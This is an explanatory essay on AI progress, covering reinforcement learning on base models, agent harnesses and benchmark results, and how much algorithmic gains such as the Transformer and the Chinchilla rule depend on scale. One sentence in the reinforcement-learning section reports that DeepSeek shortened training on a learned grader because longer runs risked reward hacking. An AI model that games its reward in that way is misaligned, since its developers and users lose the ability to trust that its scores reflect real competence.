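The abilities found in base models also did not all come from scale. DeepSeek reports that V3-Base's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. Some web pages in it also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek did not add any deliberately. With newer base models, it is even harder to tell which abilities came from scale. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a reasoning stage in the training of the base model itself, and recommends using pass@k with many attempts to measure progress after that stage. If a base model from 2026 can backtrack, its developers may have trained it on text full of backtracking.

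### More computation for reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would take a model beyond its base. When they raised the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher in the end. Their models were also far smaller than V3-Base.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* gives one reason to distrust short runs, which can make it look as if reinforcement learning teaches only formatting. Early in training, its model mostly learned to put answers in the required format, and then progress seemed to stop. The researchers restarted from that plateau with a constant learning rate and trained for 2,000 more steps. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% under a scoring rule that ignored format, so the model had become better at solving the problems. These figures measure single-attempt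 accuracy, though, so the model may only have become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes.

R1-Zero's 10,400 updates show that a large model's accuracy can keep rising over a long training run. There is too little public evidence to predict how much further it would rise with ten times the computation, or whether the gains would extend to problems that V3-Base could never solve.

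Computation also helps only when a program can grade the result. For writing and other tasks without a clear answer, DeepSeek used a learned grader, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage, because longer training on such rewards risked reward hacking. DeepSeek considers long reinforcement learning an unsolved problem for tasks without a reliable grader.

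## The software around an agent

A reasoning model can work out how to repair a program, but it produces only text. Other software has to open the files, make the changes, run the tests and give the model the results. That software is the harness (also called a scaffold), and a model running in a harness is an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming. People designed most of this software. If better models make hand-designed techniques unnecessary, harnesses should shrink over time, and it should matter less whether an agent's harness is simple or elaborate.

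### What a harness does

At its simplest, a harness is a loop:

1. It puts together the context, which is all the text the model will see: the instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the history of the task so far.
2. The model writes its next message, which may ask to use a tool, for example to read a file or run a command.
3. The harness checks that the request is permitted, carries it out and adds the result to the history.
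4. The loop repeats until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens.

ReAct, a method from 2022, consists of little more than this. Most of the other parts of a harness handle long tasks, where the history outgrows the context window (the amount of text the model can process at once). A harness can drop the oldest messages (truncation) or have the model summarise them (compaction). It can also let the model save notes in files and read them later. Some harnesses start sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model with their own context. A sub-agent can search thousands of files and return only the relevant passage, so the rest doesn't fill up the main agent's context.

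Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, divide this work into six functions: converting raw results into something the model can read, building the context, controlling the loop, carrying out actions, updating memory, and enforcing permissions and budgets. They compared harnesses over 52,168 runs and found that the ranking changed with the model and the test.

### The claim that models absorb the harness

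The engineer Dan McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, describes a repeating cycle. Developers train a model inside a harness, the model learns to do part of the harness's job, and engineers delete that part. Early harnesses such as AutoGPT, from 2023, gave models full autonomy before they were reliable enough to use it. Several parts of the harness have since shrunk or moved into training:

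- ReAct began as a prompt that told a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. Developers now train this behaviour by reinforcement learning on real tasks, as OpenAI did with its coding model codex-1 in 2025.
- Earlier programming tools asked a person to approve every change. Claude Code replaced this with rules about which actions need permission.
- Anthropic deleted most of Claude Code's system prompt, as the section on prompt wording described.
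- OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows by compaction.
- Vercel, a web-hosting company, cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. This example comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*.

Vercel's result is weaker evidence for the cycle than it looks, because the model was the same before and after and so had not absorbed anything in between. The extra tools had been hurting its performance all along. Compaction is also a doubtful example, because the software still has to trigger it and carry the summary forward. Training taught the model to work well with that part of the harness, which may make the model more dependent on it.

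Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that Claude Code's engineers have redesigned its components as models improved, rather than simply removing them. McAteer also expects some parts to stay. A permission check protects the user only if it is outside the model, so he thinks harnesses will come to deal mainly with people's approval and attention.

Even where the cycle works as McAteer describes, it depends on developers as well as scale, because they choose which habits to train and build the environments where the model practises them.

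### Tests in which the harness hardly mattered

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR uses two harnesses of its own. One is a simple ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, one run of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and more runs rate the proposals. Triframe then takes the highest-rated action.

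Some readers suspected that these harnesses understated what the models could do, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into their own. METR had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. To check, it retested them with Claude Code and Codex, respectively, and published the results in February 2026. To allow for chance, it resampled the results many times and counted how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, nearly a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

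Part of the explanation may be that companies build Claude Code and Codex for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. METR also said that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model specialised for programming, might use Codex better, but doubted that the time horizon would more than double. Given the study's results, a dramatic effect is unlikely for these two models, but a moderate one is still possible.

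In a study called Exgentic, Bandel and colleagues at IBM ran five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks, without adapting the designs to individual benchmarks. According to *The Scaffolding Myth* (2026), a blog post about the study, the choice of model explained 28.2% of the variance in performance and the choice of design explained 0.6%. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, gives a more cautious account, in which the model mattered more than the design overall among closed-source models, but the design still made a difference to individual models. Both can be true, because a design that helps one model and hurts another can have almost no effect on average.

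Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, based on more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model explained, and the harness for 1.5%. As an extreme form of help, they also inserted steps from earlier successful runs into the agent's history. One or two such steps were enough to improve the results on routine workflows. The agents needed better reasoning for tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, where they improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

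In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, the choice of harness changed the average score by no more than 0.7 points in either direction. The average scores of the nine models differed by up to 27.2 points.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-3

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to infer the rules and the goal by trying actions, then complete a series of levels. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time.

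In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% at best with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

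The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Keeping its earlier work therefore raised its score more than any extra reasoning the Standard harness allowed.

ARC Prize now reports both scores and treats them as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

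Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates the progress between models. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, so the change of model still had a larger effect than the change of harness.

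Two months earlier, OpenAI had explained why memory mattered so much in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Retaining the reasoning and compacting the history raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in better scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

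#### NVIDIA's 100%

In August 2026 NVIDIA reported that its harness AVO had raised Claude Opus 5's score from a 30% baseline to 100%. AVO adds a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when progress stalls. NVIDIA had first used AVO to speed up programs for its own chips.

The 100% is the agent's score on the 25 public games, where it completed all 183 levels. The 30% is ARC Prize's verified score of 30.16%, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026), which comes from a separate, semi-private set of games and a different reasoning setting. NVIDIA acknowledges in its post that the difference between the two scores does not measure AVO's contribution. An earlier harness called VISTA, from which NVIDIA took part of AVO's design, had already completed the same 183 levels with the same model, using about 14% more actions.

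#### One model in four harnesses

A fairer comparison uses the same model and the same games. OpenAI and Rodionov both ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort on the 25 public games.

| Harness | What the model has to work with | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's harness | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3 |
| OpenAI's version | Also retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3 |
| Rodionov's general agent | Codex, with files, a command line and Python | 89.6 |
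| Rodionov's agent for ARC-AGI-3 | Also records sorted by level and attempt, a required written account of the game, and scripted restarts | 97.9 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because Rodionov's agents also received images of the games and a description of how levels and restarts work. Even so, most of the rise seems to have come from general-purpose tools such as memory, files and the ability to run code. Rodionov also used the general agent unchanged on mazes and command-line tasks. Design aimed specifically at ARC-AGI-3 added the last 8 points.

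### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the statistics. Researchers who report a share of variance usually split each score into parts. If y is the average score of model m in harness h, then

y = overall average + effect of m + effect of h + interaction

A model's effect is its average over all the harnesses minus the overall average, and a harness's effect is its average over all the models minus the overall average. The interaction is whatever remains for each pair, and it is positive when a model and a harness suit each other unusually well. Each part's contribution to the variation is the sum of its squares over all pairs.

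Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The overall average is 58.1. GLM-5.1 is 0.1 points above that average and the full harness is 5.1 points above, so the predicted score for the pair is about 63.2. The actual score is 65.5, which is 2.3 points higher, and this difference is the interaction. Across all nine model-harness pairs, the harness accounts for 88% of the variation in scores, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

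These shares look like the reverse of Exgentic's, but they depend heavily on what the researchers chose to compare. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models that were almost level on a coding leaderboard, so the choice of model could explain little of the variance. Their minimal harness had no compaction and no procedure for retrying a failed action, which made the differences between harnesses large. Ríos-García and colleagues instead compared two similar harnesses and three models of very different strength, including GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open models in five existing harnesses on medical tasks. Their result fell in between, with the harness and its interaction with the model accounting for about a quarter of the variance.

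A share of variance therefore can't show whether harnesses matter in general. It is more useful to ask when changing the harness makes a large difference.

#### Length of the task

Errors compound over the steps of an agent's task, as they do in written reasoning. In McAteer's example, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. A harness that caught half the errors would raise the completion rate to 60%, but on a one-step task it would add only 2.5 percentage points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their argument to long tasks for a similar reason.

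But a task's length isn't enough to make an elaborate harness worthwhile, since METR's suite also contains long tasks and a simple loop did as well there as Claude Code. The benefit of Claude Code also depends on the harness it replaces. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to the figures that Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected. They warn that such public comparisons mix many differences, so it is unclear what the standard harness lacked.

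#### Memory beyond the context window

Wang, Zhao and Ding found that a harness's effect on scores can depend heavily on the task. They ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a small open model from Google, in the harnesses ZeroClaw and Codex. On clinical calculations, its average scores were 8% and 9%. On questions about patient histories too long for the context window, it scored 49% in ZeroClaw and 77% in Codex. Across their experiments, harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent delivered any answer than in how good the answers were.

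However, more memory helps only if the agent can use what it remembers. Rodionov had agents solve seven practice mazes before the one that counted. The practice lowered GPT-5.5's average score at both reasoning settings. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average at one setting and had mixed effects at the other.

#### Tuning to the test or the model

Anyone can play the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so developers can adjust a harness until it does well on them. They can also aim a model's training at the benchmark. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, though this doesn't show that the company trained on the games.

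A harness that works well with one model may work badly with another. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general work tasks and found that no harness was best for every model. The best and worst harness differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models, and by 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. On a further 26 tasks involving images and other media, Kimi K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw.

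Yao and colleagues also found that better models varied less across harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. This is some of the best evidence for McAteer's view that models are taking over functions of the harness, although better post-training could explain the pattern as easily as scale. The pattern is weaker when only fully completed tasks count. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but the share of tasks it fully completed still varied by 9 points across harnesses. McAteer concludes that half the agent is the harness, citing an earlier version of the benchmark with 106 tasks and a spread of 23.8 points. The current version is larger and supports a lower estimate for most models.

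#### Training with the harness

OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. The Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 lacked both features, so Sol had to work in a way it had not learned. This probably explains much of the effect.

A model does not always score higher in its own developer's harness. On Harness-Bench's general tasks, all three versions of GPT-5.6 scored lower in OpenAI's Codex than in OpenClaw. Sol, for example, scored 69.8 in Codex and 73.1 in OpenClaw. On tasks with images and other media, all three did better in Codex. Training seems to matter most when a different harness lacks a particular feature, and much less when it offers the same features in another form.

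### Agents that build their own tools

An agent with access to files and code can add to its harness while it works. ARC Prize saw Astra do this in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model run its own programs. Astra wrote different tools for each game, including programs to read the board, search for moves and keep notes. In a maze with guards, it began with a program to find a route, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols and one to check its predictions against what happened. No person had designed these tools, but PRO-LONG's developers had supplied the loop and the place to run code. ARC Prize did not report how Astra would have scored in PRO-LONG without its own tools, so how much they helped is unknown.

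If strong models can build what they need, procedures written by people should become redundant. Rodionov tested this by comparing his general agent with one he had designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The general agent was given the same facts about levels and restarts, and its instructions allowed it to organise its records in any way. The specialised agent scored 26 points higher with GPT-5.5 at high effort, but only 8 points higher with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort.

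Sol already scored 89.6% without the special design and had little room to improve, so its smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that it needed the harness less. The special design removed 35% of GPT-5.5's shortfall from 100% and 79% of Sol's. Human design still helped in the strongest configuration that Rodionov tested.

In one small change, Rodionov let a script, instead of the model, decide when to restart after losing, although the description of the games already told the agent to do so. He had also told this agent to stop and report difficulties. Depending on the model and its reasoning effort, the script closed 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to the special design. The model evidently did not always apply the restart rule well. The improvements also used more tokens, and Rodionov could not separate the benefit of a better procedure from the benefit of more computation.

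Other methods revise the harness between attempts, much as prompt search revises a prompt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite one such system, which automatically rewrote a coding harness. It raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0% without changing the model's weights.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) asks agents to build a complete harness, then runs other models in it and compares the results with Claude Code. On three tasks in optimising low-level programs, Claude Opus 5.5 built the best of the eligible harnesses, but Claude Code still did better. Kimi K3's harness ranked behind both over all five tasks, but with MiniMax M3 running inside, it got the best result of the three leading agent-built harnesses. With only five tasks and three models, a single success on a pass-or-fail task moves a harness's score by nearly 7 points, so the ranking could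 easily change. Some of the agents also had a human-built harness to start from. Kimi K3, for example, built its harness while running in Claude Code.

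## The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for sizing training data

A model can learn to reason in steps, and an agent can write its own tools, but developers have to choose a model's architecture and the amount of training text before training starts. Two of their most valuable decisions were switching to the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, and adopting the Chinchilla rule, DeepMind's 2022 advice on how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more text. Yet both seem to save far more computation in large training runs than in small ones, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better algorithms may come from scale.

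### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the two statistically. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, training data and error on standard collections of text. They started from a known formula for how the error falls:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however big the model is, because no model can predict text perfectly. To represent better algorithms, the team multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that each parameter and token counts for more in a newer model.

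On this basis, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that adds up to about a 22,000-fold reduction. Developers increased the computation they used about a millionfold over the same years, and Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to scaling.

Ho and colleagues got the 22,000-fold gain by extending the trend. Nobody has observed a gain that large, and they found no saving of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also warned that some techniques work better at some scales than at others. Their example was the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading kind of recurrent network before the Transformer, which can be more efficient than the Transformer in small models.

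They could hardly have detected such an effect, because they assumed in their formula that a Transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every size. The formula puts the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 6.6 at 1e22 FLOP and 7.2 at 1e25 FLOP. Epoch AI equates this gain with almost two years of algorithmic progress, and the gain from the Chinchilla rule with 8 to 16 months.

### Looking for the gain in small models

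Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000 by experiment. They have revised the paper since, and the figures here come from the latest version. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Researchers call this an ablation. The gains were small:

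- Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a workable range. Doing it before each layer instead of after gave a gain of 1.87.
- The AdamW optimiser gave a gain of 1.67 over stochastic gradient descent, an older and simpler method.
- Rotary encoding, a newer way of telling the model where each token stands in the text, gave 1.44.
- A newer activation function, the simple formula that each unit of the network applies to its input, gave 1.17.
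- The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four older components at once. Multiplying the components' separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9. The researchers compare measuring the gains separately to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

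Three further advances were too hard to test on such small models, so the team took rough figures from other papers. They used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 3 for better data. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

### How a gain can grow with the size of the run

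Ablations on one small model would miss any technique whose gain grows with scale. Two methods will behave this way if their losses fall at different rates. Let C be the computation used in training, and suppose that the excess loss (the part above E) is

a · C^(−α) for the old method

b · C^(−β) for the new one

To find the gain, take an old-method run that uses C and ask what computation C′ the new method needs for the same loss. Setting b · C′^(−β) equal to a · C^(−α) and solving for C′ gives

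C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

so the gain is

C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every size, so the improvement is scale-invariant. If β is larger than α, the new method's loss falls faster and the gain keeps growing with C. With α/β = 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2, so making C 100 times larger multiplies the gain by about 2.5.

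The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a gain proportional to C^0.2, where C is computation, rises by about a third every year, even if nobody invents anything after the first year.

The gain also depends on which method's budget is used to express it. In terms of the new method's budget, C′, the gain is (a/b)^(1/α) · C′^(β/α − 1), and a hundredfold increase in C′ raises it 3.2 times.

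### Transformers against LSTMs

To measure the exponents, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family and put the irreducible loss at 1.9. The excess loss fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and as C^(−0.093) for modern Transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

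The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so its curve was almost parallel to the modern one. Returning to stochastic gradient descent did not noticeably change the slope either. The components researchers have added since 2017 therefore look close to scale-invariant, unlike the Transformer itself.

The team then extended the curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their estimate for a typical notable model of 2023. The total gain there is 3,360, made up of three factors:

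- 352 for replacing LSTMs with Transformers sized according to an earlier rule
- 3.7 for changing to the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6 for all the scale-invariant improvements, including mixture of experts

Because the factors multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms. The natural logarithm of 3,360 is 8.1. The first two factors together contribute 7.2 of that, or 88%, and the Transformer alone contributes 72%.

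Without the sizing rule or later refinements, the original Transformer had a gain of about 6 over an LSTM in the small models. At 1.3e22 FLOP, a well-sized early Transformer has a gain of about 1,300. The design is nearly the same in both cases, and the extra factor of more than 200 comes from the size of the run. But no amount of computation would have produced any of this gain if developers had kept using LSTMs.

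We can check the extrapolation against other evidence at one intermediate point, the training budgets of 2017, where the curves imply a gain of about 77. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) calculated a gain of 20 to 50 from the original Transformer experiments on translation. In those experiments, the best older system for translating English into French took 7.7e19 FLOP to train, and a small Transformer did at least as well with 3.3e18. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, also on translation, that found a gain of 61. These figures are lower than 77 but much higher than 7.9, as expected if the gain grows with scale.

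Gundlach and colleagues fall short of the 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5. The shortfall may be larger, because they treat 22,000 as the gain from 2012 to 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. If the compute needed halved every 8 months for all eleven years, the gain would be about 93,000-fold.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

A developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text, because training computation is roughly six times parameters times tokens. Parameters and tokens reduce separate terms in the formula for the loss. If a developer uses nearly the whole budget on parameters, the data term stays large and the extra parameters are mostly wasted.

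In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models of different sizes and concluded that most of any extra computation should go to adding parameters. By their rule, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is the amount of computation used in training. With ten times the computation, a developer would make the model 5.4 times bigger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. Their rule works out at about 20 tokens per parameter, and they named a model they trained this way Chinchilla.

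Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to how his team ran its experiments. The team used small models and did not count their embedding parameters, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table makes up a large share of a small model (about 13 million of the 29 million parameters in Gundlach's largest Transformer) but very little of a model with hundreds of billions. The team also used a warm-up, the opening stage in which the learning rate rises, of the same length in every run, so it took up a larger share of short runs than of long ones.

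None of this did much harm at the sizes the team tested. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla loss formula is correct and derived a formula for what a developer gains by switching rules. The table applies their formula to runs of different sizes.

| Training run (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter under Kaplan's rule | Gain from switching to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 1e19 | 23 | 1.0 |
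| 1e20 | 8 | 1.2 |
| 1e21 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1e22 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 1e23 | 0.3 | 7.3 |

At 1e19 FLOP, the two rules produce almost the same result, so using one instead of the other brings no gain. A slightly wrong exponent has little effect at compute levels close to those of the experiments used to estimate it, but the error compounds with every tenfold increase in compute. Only a developer who could afford larger runs had much chance of noticing the error.

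Developers did not follow Kaplan's rule as strictly as the table assumes. GPT-3 trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM on 1.4, several times more than this version of the rule recommends for runs of their size. Using their actual sizes in the loss formula, the Chinchilla rule would have cut the computation about threefold for GPT-3 and 3.6-fold for PaLM. Ho and colleagues also estimated a gain of about fourfold at PaLM's scale, and 1.75-fold at GPT-2's. At 20 tokens per parameter, the computation used for GPT-3 could have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size, on about a trillion tokens.

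So the gain grew with scale, but it probably levelled off at three or four in practice. The Transformer's share of the total of 3,360 matters much more, and is also the share that depends most on extrapolation.

### Other techniques that may depend on scale

Before Gundlach's experiments, Sanderson and colleagues had suggested that major changes of architecture help mainly in large training runs. They call an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or not at all at low computation but a lot at high computation, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at both. From published results, they class the Transformer, mixture of experts and sparse attention (which relates each token to only some of the earlier ones) as compute-dependent. Their estimated gains for these range from about 5 to 50, compared with about 1.7 each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which they class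 as compute-independent.

They then tested five techniques on small versions of GPT-2, training each model for 50,000 steps. Multi-query attention saves memory when a model generates text. The table shows the compute-equivalent gains.

| Technique | Their classification | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
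| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (faster use of the chip's memory) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their classification, since the compute-dependent techniques hurt the smaller model and hardly affected the larger one. But neither technique showed a benefit, and two model sizes that differ by a factor of about two are weak evidence of a trend. The techniques that they classify as compute-independent also helped the larger model much less than the smaller one. If their combined gain kept falling at that rate, it would soon disappear.

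The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Both attention variants finished with a lower loss than the plain model, so by the researchers' definition their gains should be at least 1, but the reported gains are 0.96 and 0.93. Gundlach's scaling runs are better evidence on this question because they cover more sizes and include the Transformer itself.

The gain from mixture of experts remains unsettled. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 7 to 11, but the upper figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, and the two models differ in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues use a gain of 2 and assume it stays constant with scale. They note that developers have since found better ways to increase the number of experts, which might make the gain grow with scale.

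### Progress relative to what

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the same series of models can show different rates of algorithmic progress, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains the same design, a modern Transformer with mixture of experts, on a bigger budget every year. The design's efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its gain over an ordinary modern Transformer is always a factor of 2, so that growth rate is zero.

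A forecaster who measures progress from an old baseline, such as the LSTM, could therefore record rapid improvement for years without anybody having a new idea. The improvement would be real, but it would be useless to a developer who already has a Transformer, and it would stop if budgets stopped growing.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

At six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest Transformer in the scaling runs took about 2e17 FLOP to train. The target of 1.3e22 FLOP is 65,000 times larger. The published exponents reproduce the team's totals only if 1.3e22 FLOP is the Transformer's budget, in which case an LSTM would need over 4e25 FLOP to match the Transformer. That is an even larger extrapolation, because no LSTM in the experiments used much more than 1e17 FLOP.

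Small errors in the exponents can change the total greatly when extrapolating this far. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so that conclusion is firmer than the figure of 3,360. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to about 1e23 FLOP and, according to Epoch AI, arrived at more than 20,000.

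The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope. Something similar happened with optimisers, where stochastic gradient descent looked hopeless for Transformers until other researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. But the LSTM comparison used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers may have a greater advantage on long texts, so the measured gap could be either too large or too small.

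The total of 3,360 leaves out progress from better training data, and the study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or other post-training. Epoch AI points to separate work on reinforcement learning in which better algorithms also changed the slope of the training curves. If that holds generally, reasoning models may show the same pattern.

### Whitfill's objection to the statistics

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains a weakness in the figure of 22,000. Ho and colleagues assumed that every lab has equally good algorithms in a given year, but some labs are ahead, and they choose their budgets knowing how good their algorithms are.

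If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons. A statistical fit that doesn't account for the quality of the algorithms will attribute all of the improvement to data, and so underestimate algorithmic progress. If labs with better algorithms use less data, the fit will overestimate it. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could be estimated at 16.5% in the first case or 93% in the second.

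He suspects the published figure is too high. In controlled experiments, the exponent β, which measures how strongly loss responds to more data, is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. They calculated progress in the use of data by dividing the yearly improvement, 0.036, by β. With their value the result is 0.9, meaning each token becomes about 2.5 times as useful every year. With the experimental value the result is about nine times smaller, 0.097, or a gain of about 10% a year.

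Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues blame the range of model sizes in their data, which makes it hard to tell a large exponent from a small one. Applying a ninefold correction to the whole estimate would go too far. The correction divides the growth rate, so it would reduce a total gain of 22,000-fold to about 3-fold, less than the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly in tiny models. Their experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researchers chose which algorithm got which budget. Whitfill recommends this kind of study, but nobody has published one at the scale of a leading model.

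### How widely the estimates range

Other estimates of software progress, which includes better data as well as better algorithms, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year when their margins of error are included. Most central estimates are between 3-fold and 20-fold. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives its author's views and not necessarily the organisation's, collects these estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6-fold by its main method and 10-fold or 20-fold by others. It had too little data on models of different sizes to test whether the gains depend on scale.

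One common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less computation, and fit a trend line to them. With few models, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. A line through those two models implies a fivefold gain in efficiency every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year.

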